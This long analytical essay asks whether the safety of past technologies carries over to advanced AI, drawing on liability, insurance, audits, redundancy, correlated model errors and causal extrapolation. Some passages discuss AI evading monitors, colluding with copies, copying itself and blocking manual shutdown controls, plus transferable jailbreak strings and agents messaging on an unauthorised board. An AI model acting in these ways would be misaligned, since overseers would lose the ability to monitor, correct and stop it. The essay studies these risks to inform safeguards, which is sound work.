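In 2025, the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, also makes some claims easier to prove. It counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or its role in the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a person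 harmed by some downloadable models may be able to sue only whoever ran the model.

Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

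Insurers mainly fear that many customers will suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the firms use one model, and a flaw in it has a 1 percent yearly chance of harming them all at once, the average cost is the same, but a year when the flaw causes that harm costs $10 billion. Boiler insurers faced less of this risk, because corrosion in one mill didn't spread to the next.

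Other companies see a business opportunity in insuring AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from faulty AI products such as chatbots. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines a written standard for AI agents with testing and insurance, much as fire underwriters did for wiring.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and that governments buying from leading AI companies require explicit cover for those risks. Either decision on exclusions could help. A company that loses its cover has to bear the risk itself, while an insurer that can't exclude AI has a reason to demand inspections. Both would be more useful than the present uncertainty, in which a firm may not know whether its general policy covers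 an AI agent's mistakes.

Brundage and colleagues' main proposal is for independent auditors to check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information. The audits would cover systems that a company uses only internally, which matters because the 2026 incidents began in internal tests. Since a model can change within days, auditors would also monitor it continuously and withdraw findings that no longer held. The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

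AI auditors could become afraid to press a paying customer, as the insurer at Redcar was. That includes the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

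### Legal ownership without real control

All these remedies assume that human owners will still be able to direct what they own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues question this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because people could vote, buy and protest, and partly because these institutions couldn't run without human labour. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A company that needs staff has to worry that they may refuse orders or quit.

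If AI systems do the work more cheaply, this second source of influence weakens, even if no AI system seeks power. An executive who insists on understanding every contract will lose business to one who lets AI negotiate, so competition pushes owners to delegate more. As wages fall, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments that collect most of their taxes from AI companies have less reason to listen to citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to shape laws and opinion.

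People might still own all the shares and hold the legal right to switch the AI systems off. But an owner who didn't understand the business could not judge when to use that right, and a country that depended on AI for food and defence could not use it without putting both at risk. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent, which would make it an irrecoverable outcome even though no single disaster caused it.

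Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intended. People could then ask their AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence and to defend their interests. This would help owners who didn't understand their businesses, but it would help less with competition, because an adviser might correctly tell a company that slowing down alone would ruin it. Owners would still need laws or agreements that bound their competitors as well.

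The historical evidence is also disputed. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI with oil-funded states, many of them authoritarian, that depend little on taxing their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Strong institutions may therefore survive a loss of dependence on taxpayers. But even Norway needs people to staff its offices, courts and army, so its history is evidence about only part of the argument.

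### Property rights for AI systems

By contrast, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems whose own goals conflict with ours should be given the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Such a system would then have something to lose by breaking the law, and assets with which to compensate its victims.

Their argument uses game theory. An AI system without rights must expect people to switch it off or retrain it whenever that suits them, and people must expect it to resist. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1.

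Trade makes peace more valuable. If years of exchange under enforceable contracts make peace worth 6 points to each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to switch AI systems off would work less well on its own, because the systems would have little reason to trust it. Contracts can start small, and each one that both sides keep makes the next more credible.

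Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (a payoff of 1) than by not attacking (0). The proposal therefore needs courts that both sides trust and neither can overpower. It is also of little use with AI systems that lack lasting aims, and the evidence that present systems have such aims is weak. Granting the rights too early could let AI systems gain wealth and influence without improving safety.

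The value of trading for human labour could also disappear. An AI system that is better than people at everything may still hire them, because its time is worth more in other work. But if running another copy of itself costs less than feeding a person, it has little reason to hire anyone. People could still trade land and other property, but they would then depend on AI systems to respect human ownership when those systems no longer needed human labour.

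## Redundancy

An owner can safely switch off a machine only if people can manage without it, and with past technologies they usually could. Redundancy is having several separate ways to do a job. According to this explanation, past technologies stayed safe because losing one way of doing a job never left people without any other.

Redundancy can exist inside a system or in the society around it. A boiler with both a relief valve and an automatic cut-off has backup parts, and so does an airliner with two engines. A society has redundancy when other technologies, regions and institutions keep working after one fails. The North American grid's spare capacity did not prevent the 2003 blackout, but hospitals had generators, people had candles and battery radios, and the surrounding regions still had power.

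Redundancy in society explains the absence of irrecoverable outcomes much better than backup parts do. A second safety valve on a boiler makes an explosion less likely, but a boiler explosion could not have ended humanity. If every steam engine in Britain had stopped on the same day in 1850, many people would have gone hungry, but horses, sailing ships and water wheels still did much of the country's work.

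This protection weakened as people came to depend on newer technologies. A country that lost all its electricity today would soon struggle to pump water and keep food cold. No general-purpose technology has failed everywhere at once, so nobody knows how well the alternatives would have worked.

Alternatives to a technology help mainly when it stops working, and less when it works but does harm, as engines have done to the climate. Backup parts matter more for humanity's survival in systems where a single failure could be irrecoverable, such as those that control nuclear weapons.

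### The effect of a shared cause

Suppose a plant has three safeguards, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001.

Real safeguards are rarely that separate. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once, such as a flood that reaches both the main pump and the spare. Let p be the probability that one safeguard fails, n the number of safeguards, and β the share of failures that have a common cause. Then

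P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, which disables every safeguard at once, so adding safeguards doesn't reduce it. The second term is the probability that every safeguard fails separately. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the second is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The total is about 0.001, a thousand times higher than if all failures were independent.

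| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind after the second reduces the risk by almost nothing. Engineers gain more by making the safeguards differ, for example by using separate power supplies or parts from different manufacturers. With three safeguards, halving β, the fraction of failures that affect all of them at once, roughly halves the risk.

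Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of individual parts and then ignore the tiny result. The probabilities may come from the manufacturer and assume perfect maintenance. Multiplying them also leaves out how parts affect one another.

### Reactors and airliners

Nuclear engineers put several barriers between radioactive fuel and the public. In most reactors, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the reactor's core melted, but the containment building, which the reactor at Chernobyl lacked, kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

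The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan also had many layers of protection. When an earthquake cut off its outside power on 11 March 2011, the working reactors shut down automatically and diesel generators started running the cooling pumps. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power, and three reactors melted down. If the other 12 generators each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, all 12 would fail together once in 10^24 emergencies. But one wave could disable them all, along with the electrical equipment that distributed their power.

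The surviving generator was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, and it helped save two other reactors. The operator had planned for a wave of about 6 metres, although its own 2008 calculations had shown that one of more than 15 metres was possible.

Japan had alternatives that the plant lacked. It had been getting more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, yet it ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015. Power companies burned more imported gas, coal and oil, and customers used less electricity. This raised costs and pollution, but the country kept functioning.

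Aviation has also had failures in which one cause disabled every redundant system. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner burst, and fragments cut pipes that ran close together, disabling all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The plane crashed in Iowa, killing 112 of the 296 people on board. In 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three failed in flight, and the crew landed only because they restarted one.

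Airlines now try not to let one mechanic do the same job on both engines of an aircraft before a long flight over water. Such rules reduce β, the share of failures that affect redundant parts together, instead of adding engines. The very low accident rate of modern airlines suggests that layered safety works well when people keep looking for causes that could make several layers fail at once.

### How safeguards can add risk

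The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators can't fully see. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, explains tight coupling as a lack of slack between parts, so that trouble in one immediately affects the next.

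Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, and the operators' response made sense given what they could see.

*Viewpoint*, by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, summarises Perrow's claim that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems if people run them for long enough. The claim leaves open how long that is. A system with a yearly accident probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of an accident within a thousand years, and a system a thousand times safer will also have one eventually. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, but flying has become far safer since 1959. Perrow's argument is therefore strongest where even one accident would be unacceptable.

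Other researchers studied organisations that had few accidents despite dangerous work, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. They credited constant training, a priority on safety, authority for junior staff to act, and redundancy. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces, and found more support for Perrow's.

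Sagan later described three ways extra safeguards can backfire. They can add complexity and new common causes of failure, lead each person to assume that somebody else will deal with a problem, and make people feel safe enough to take bigger risks. One of his examples was that adding bodyguards also adds people who could attack the person they protect, as Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did in 1984.

Suppose each safeguard in the earlier example also has a 0.0001 probability of causing an accident. The total risk is then about 0.00128 with two safeguards, 0.00130 with three and 0.00140 with four, so the third and fourth make the plant more dangerous. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which many companies had installed as a safeguard, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

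Maas argues that AI may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because it is opaque and can act faster than a supervisor can intervene. Monitors and tripwires are also extra parts that can fail unnoticed, and people may trust them too much. In 2003, for example, crews of American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq trusted automated systems that had mistaken friendly aircraft for enemies. Maas expects less danger where people act on an AI system's output slowly enough to catch mistakes, as when a court uses it in sentencing.

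### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar idea to society as a whole. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that limiting access to powerful AI relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience distributes defences across society. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the chokepoint fails, and a society that relied on it will be unprepared.

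They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get around as enriched uranium, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to license new models, restrict downloads and perhaps limit the movement of researchers. Each new digital technology could then lead to demands for similar restrictions.

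Their main historical evidence is software security. Internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers. Companies built safer browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, installed fixes sooner and paid outsiders to report flaws. Automated tools had become "superhuman" at finding flaws long before language models did. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to the software they were testing.

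Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this transition was not smooth. For a time, 15-year-olds could shut down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the harm. They don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default either. Resilience also requires many agencies and businesses to cooperate, and they admit the US government is poor at organising this. They think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

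Their argument is persuasive for harms that society can absorb, but resilience can't restore anything after an irrecoverable outcome. The worms they cite also did limited damage, so we can't infer from them that resilience would be enough against something much more destructive.

### Software flaws in 2026

The surge in AI-found software flaws is an early test of their case. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a report from the German technology site KIberblick. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI.

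A published flaw was already in the software, so it isn't a new danger in itself. Publication helps defenders repair it but also helps attackers find it. KIberblick reports, from VulnCheck's figures, that the share of flaws attackers use has stayed at about 1.4 percent. At that share, the number of flaws attackers use roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400, when the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222.

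Google counts far fewer exploited flaws but also finds an increase. It counted 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two thirds higher (Greig 2026, in *Google*). Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws, possibly by using AI to compare software before and after a repair. Releasing a repair can therefore endanger everyone who hasn't yet installed it.

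Software flaws are also being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and publishes a running tally.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

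Between May and November, the share of flaws repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it.

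VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts 217 repairs, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws since then. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

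Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. The jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 therefore mostly reflects better record-keeping, though VulnCheck treats it as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first.

The delays start before a report reaches anyone. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94 percent of those reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human capacity to check findings as the bottleneck. The new service lets projects ask for unchecked reports, which moves the checking to their maintainers. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports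 and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline is sensible if attackers are about to find the flaw anyway, but it doesn't increase the number of maintainers available to fix it.

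So far the evidence moderately supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Attacks have increased, but the large number of newly found flaws has not caused a collapse. Resilience can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic also restricted access to its Mythos model by starting its search with selected partners. The backlog also shows that giving defenders the same tools isn't enough if they lack the staff to act on the results.

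### Whether many AI systems are separate

A society that uses dozens of AI models from different companies seems to have plenty of redundancy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make different mistakes. They analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

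Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

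The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would choose the same ones more often than chance. The models tested are also old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from running a power grid. Still, better models made more similar mistakes, which suggests that progress alone won't make their errors independent.

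The CV test shows how shared errors can accumulate. In a simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, but applying to 20 firms gave them far fewer than 20 independent chances.

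AI systems also share equipment and suppliers. A few companies develop the strongest models, which many other products run on. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together supply well over half of the world's rented cloud computing. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude, although rival companies run them.

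A shared weakness that attackers could exploit would be worse than an outage of this kind, which only makes AI unavailable. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of odd-looking text on small, freely available models, and found that the same strings could make several companies' chatbots comply with harmful requests. The strings rarely worked on Claude 2, so differences between models provided some protection.

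### Rival systems as checks on each other

Many AI systems could still be safer than one if they checked each other. A company whose AI monitors a competitor's agent has no commercial reason to excuse the agent's mistakes, and the monitor can read far more of the agent's actions than a person could.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using one AI model to check another would help, but less than an independent check would. They used some models as judges, which marked another model's answer correct if it matched their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because the judge and the model made some of the same errors. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

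Suppose a judge answers incorrectly half of the questions that another model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as that model in 60 percent of those cases. It then approves 30 percent of the model's errors and catches 70 percent, which makes it a worthwhile check. Adding a second judge would reduce the share of missed errors to 9 percent if it were independent of the first, but the share would stay at 30 percent if both judges missed exactly the same errors.

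Companies could choose monitors whose mistakes overlap least with those of the system they watch, which requires measuring the overlap. Kim and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards track it. Companies could reduce the overlap further with checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as software tests, fixed spending limits and people who inspect a sample of the work.

These calculations treat errors as accidents. An AI system that wanted to evade its monitor could search for the monitor's blind spots, and copies or rivals with compatible goals could help each other. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board before the Hugging Face break-in, so separate agents can cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend. Nobody has shown that rival companies' deployed systems would cooperate to escape control, but a safety plan that relies on rivalry should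 include a test for it.

### Keeping the means to do without AI

People could recover from a flaw shared by every AI system if they were still able to do the work themselves. Older methods stayed in use for decades after steam and electricity were introduced. With AI, the older method is often a person's skill, which can fade while the person is still in the job.

Some early evidence supports this. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

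Hospitals, power companies and governments could preserve this redundancy by keeping staff in practice and regularly running essential services without AI. That costs money every year and brings no visible return until something fails, so competition will tend to erode the redundancy. It would also protect them only if the manual controls worked when an AI system was trying to stop people from using them.

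## What carries over if the causes worked singly or together

Redundancy can depend on the technology having no goals, since an AI system with goals might try to block the manual controls kept as a backup. Several of the other explanations also depend on one another, so we can't tell how much protection remains by checking each one separately.

### How the explanations depend on one another

| Explanation | What it needs in order to work | Explanations that can supply it |
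|---|---|---|
| Correction | Failures that people survive and notice, and that spread more slowly than the repair | Bounded capability, slow diffusion |
| Human ownership | An owner who can stop the system and manage without it | Lack of goals, redundancy |
| Redundancy | Failures that don't strike every backup together | Lack of goals |
| Slow diffusion | People who use the delay to find and repair faults | Correction |

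Correction depends most on the other causes, since Americans could keep learning from boiler explosions only because each one was small. Ownership also depends on other causes. If a company's AI agent has copied itself to other people's computers, the company may still own the agent in law but can no longer stop it by switching off its own machines.

Bounded capability depends least on the other factors, since a boiler explosion does limited damage even if the owner is careless and the inspector is late. Lack of goals supports more of the other explanations than any other factor does. An AI system with lasting goals could hide its failures, resist its owner and coordinate with its copies, which would weaken correction, ownership and redundancy together.

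### Causes that work in sets

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) explains what it means to call one of several interdependent conditions a cause. He starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house wouldn't have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were enough together, and the last two would not have been enough without the short circuit.

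Mackie calls such a cause an "inus condition", which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The full set of ways to produce an effect then has the form

(A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) …

Each bracket is a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the effect, but wouldn't be if any one were removed. Correction may have been an inus condition of the safety record, meaning a necessary part of one such set. It wasn't enough by itself, because it worked only if failures were survivable, and some technologies might have stayed safe without it.

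Mackie also points out that a question about causes is incomplete until we say which cases we are comparing. "What causes influenza?" may mean why some people catch it and others don't, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus do. In the second question, the virus is part of the background. An engineer who compares one boiler with another takes their limited energy for granted and credits inspection for safety. Someone who compares boilers with nuclear weapons credits the limited energy. Both can be right, but only the second comparison is of much use in judging a technology that might lack the limit.

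Whether the causes worked singly or together also affects what we can infer from finding one of them. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the example of two independent coin tosses. Once we know that at least one coin landed tails, what we learn about one toss changes the odds for the other. The chance that the first coin landed tails is two in three, but it falls to one in two if we then learn that the second did. Similarly, good evidence for bounded capability gives us less reason to believe in the other five causes if any one of the six was enough to keep technologies safe, but not if all six were needed.

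### One calculation under three causal structures

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of each condition holding for advanced AI are 0.2 for lack of goals, 0.2 for bounded capability, 0.5 for slow diffusion, 0.6 for correction, 0.7 for ownership and 0.5 for redundancy, and assume for now that the conditions are independent. The chance that the old protection carries over then depends on how the causes combined.

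If one unknown cause did all the work, and each of the six is equally likely to be that cause, the chance is the average:

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.45

If all six were needed, every condition has to hold:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0042

If any one was enough, the protection is lost only when all six conditions fail:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.98

So the same beliefs about AI can imply anything from near-certain loss of the protection to its near-certain survival, depending on whether the causes worked singly or together. Modest changes to the six inputs affect the result much less.

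| Causal structure | Each chance 0.1 lower | Chances as given | Each chance 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown cause | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| All six needed | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Any one enough | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

For someone who finds the three structures equally likely, the average is about 0.48. Making all six chances 0.1 higher raises it to about 0.52. Moving a tenth of one's belief from "all six needed" to "any one enough" instead raises it to about 0.58. So whether AI will spread in five years or fifteen, which people argue about, may matter less than whether the causes worked singly or together.

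The single-cause result also depends on treating the six candidates as equally likely. If bounded capability has a 0.5 chance of being the cause and the other five have a 0.1 chance each, the result falls from 0.45 to 0.35.

None of the three structures fits history very well. Nuclear weapons lacked bounded capability and the fastest computer worms lacked slow diffusion, yet neither caused an irrecoverable outcome, so either those conditions weren't always needed or people were lucky. The idea that any one condition is enough is harder to test, because several of the other conditions still held even in these cases.

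A mixture like Mackie's is more plausible. Worms did limited damage and experts repaired the flaws, while nuclear weapons had no goals, spread slowly and stayed in the hands of a few governments. A formula that fits both cases is

(bounded capability and correction) or (lack of goals and slow diffusion and ownership)

With the original chances, the two brackets hold with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.07, and at least one holds with a probability of about 0.18. Other formulas fit the same cases, so this number is only an example, but it shows that a technology can have several separate ways of staying safe and still be unlikely to keep any of them.

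Advanced AI could lose the protection that earlier technologies had and still not cause a catastrophe. Suppose it would have a 5 percent chance of causing an irrecoverable outcome without that protection, and no chance with it. The overall risk would be about 5 percent if all six causes were needed, 2.8 percent if only one of them was responsible and we don't know which, and 0.1 percent if any one was enough. Safeguards that steam and electricity never had, such as training a system to accept shutdown, could reduce the assumed 5 percent.

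### When the conditions are linked

The calculation so far assumes that the conditions fail independently, but they can share a cause. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to contain. In the easy case, the chances that the six conditions hold, in the same order as before, are 0.35, 0.35, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.75. In the hard case, they are 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25. The average for each condition is the same as before, but the conditions now tend to hold or fail together.

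In the most extreme version, the conditions fail in a fixed order as AI becomes harder to contain. The probability that all six hold is then that of the least likely one, 0.2, and the probability that at least one holds is that of the most likely one, 0.7.

Protections are linked in a different way when one does nothing without another. Suppose correction works only if capability is bounded, and ownership and redundancy work only if AI lacks goals. If the original 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 are their chances of working when that requirement is met, their overall chances fall to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for correction, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for ownership and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for redundancy.

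| How the conditions are linked | One unknown cause | All six needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| Tend to fail together | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Fail in a fixed order | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Three of them useless without another | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.68 |

Links of either kind between the causes make "any one enough" much less reassuring. In the last row, correction, ownership and redundancy each work only when a condition that would be enough by itself already holds. They therefore add nothing to the chance of keeping the protection, which depends entirely on lack of goals, bounded capability and slow diffusion.

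Shared causes have the opposite effect if all six conditions were needed, because they also make the conditions more likely to hold together. The chance that all six hold rises from 0.004 to 0.03 in the milder case. These links should therefore slightly encourage someone who thinks safety needed every condition, but worry someone who is counting on at least one to hold.

### Moving a causal claim to a new case

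Even if we knew what had kept steam and electricity safe, we would need a reason to apply that knowledge to AI. Pearl and Bareinboim call this problem "transportability". They ask when researchers can use experiments in one population to infer causal effects in another, where they can only observe.

In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, researchers can combine the Los Angeles results for each age group with New York's mix of ages:

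P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here do(x) means giving everyone the treatment, y is the outcome, z is an age group, and the star marks New York. The sum runs over all age groups. Suppose the treatment cures 60 percent of younger people and 30 percent of older people. If Los Angeles is 70 percent young, the treatment cures 51 percent of people there. If New York is 40 percent young, the predicted cure rate there is 42 percent.

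This adjustment is wrong if z is only correlated with age. Suppose researchers record how well people speak the language, which has no effect on the treatment, and New Yorkers score differently only because they learn it earlier. If the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If ages also differ, researchers may need to adjust the result. The data on language skills can be identical in both cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ.

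Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a "selection diagram", which has arrows from causes to effects and a marker at each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether "commonalities override differences". If every mechanism had a marker, nothing researchers learned in Los Angeles would help in New York.

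A diagram for slow diffusion might run from how fast a technology spreads, to how many faulty copies exist when the repair is ready, to the harm. If AI differs only in spreading faster, that difference is like New York's older population, and we can recalculate with AI's speed. If an AI system also hides faults or resists repair, the repair mechanism has changed too, so we can't use decades of data about steam engines to predict how long the repair will take.

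Pearl and Bareinboim start with an effect that has already been measured, but confounding has left the causes of the safety record unsettled. When we use that record to make claims about AI, we are therefore uncertain about why past technologies stayed safe as well as about how AI differs from them.

### The extrapolator's circle

To put the markers in the right places, we already have to know something about the new case. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). We study one case because we can't study another directly, but to show that the two are similar enough, we may already need to know what we hoped the first would teach us about the second.

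Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons made by mould. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott explains that aflatoxins caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers couldn't deliberately poison people to find out which animal humans resembled, so they compared how the three species process the poison. Rats proved to be the better guide. Mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless in the second stage of metabolism, while rats and humans were not. Human cells in laboratory dishes also developed the same type of mutation as cells in living rats.

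Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers focus on the stages where species are likely to differ, especially a late stage that every effect has to pass through, so they don't need to know the whole process in humans. If the two species match at that late stage, differences at earlier stages matter less.

Khosrowi (2019) argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that the method is much harder to use for predictions than for explanations. People had already eaten food containing aflatoxins, and some had developed liver cancer, so researchers were explaining something they could observe. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried locally. For example, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one country, but people in another may use them for fishing. A survey of current behaviour can't show this if nobody there has received a net.

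Advanced AI presents this harder kind of problem, because people want to know whether a system will be safe before they build or release it. Khosrowi suggests some partial solutions. Researchers can test one part of the process, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and ask people how they would use the nets. The equivalent for AI is to test protections separately on existing systems, for example by checking whether an owner can stop an agent halfway through a task or whether a monitor detects a planted fault.

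Testing whether people can stop the system is particularly informative because many different failures become irrecoverable only if people can't stop it and repair the damage in time. A reliable shutdown would therefore protect against faults nobody had identified. It would do less against harm that was already complete when people noticed it, and success in stopping present systems is weaker evidence about more capable ones.

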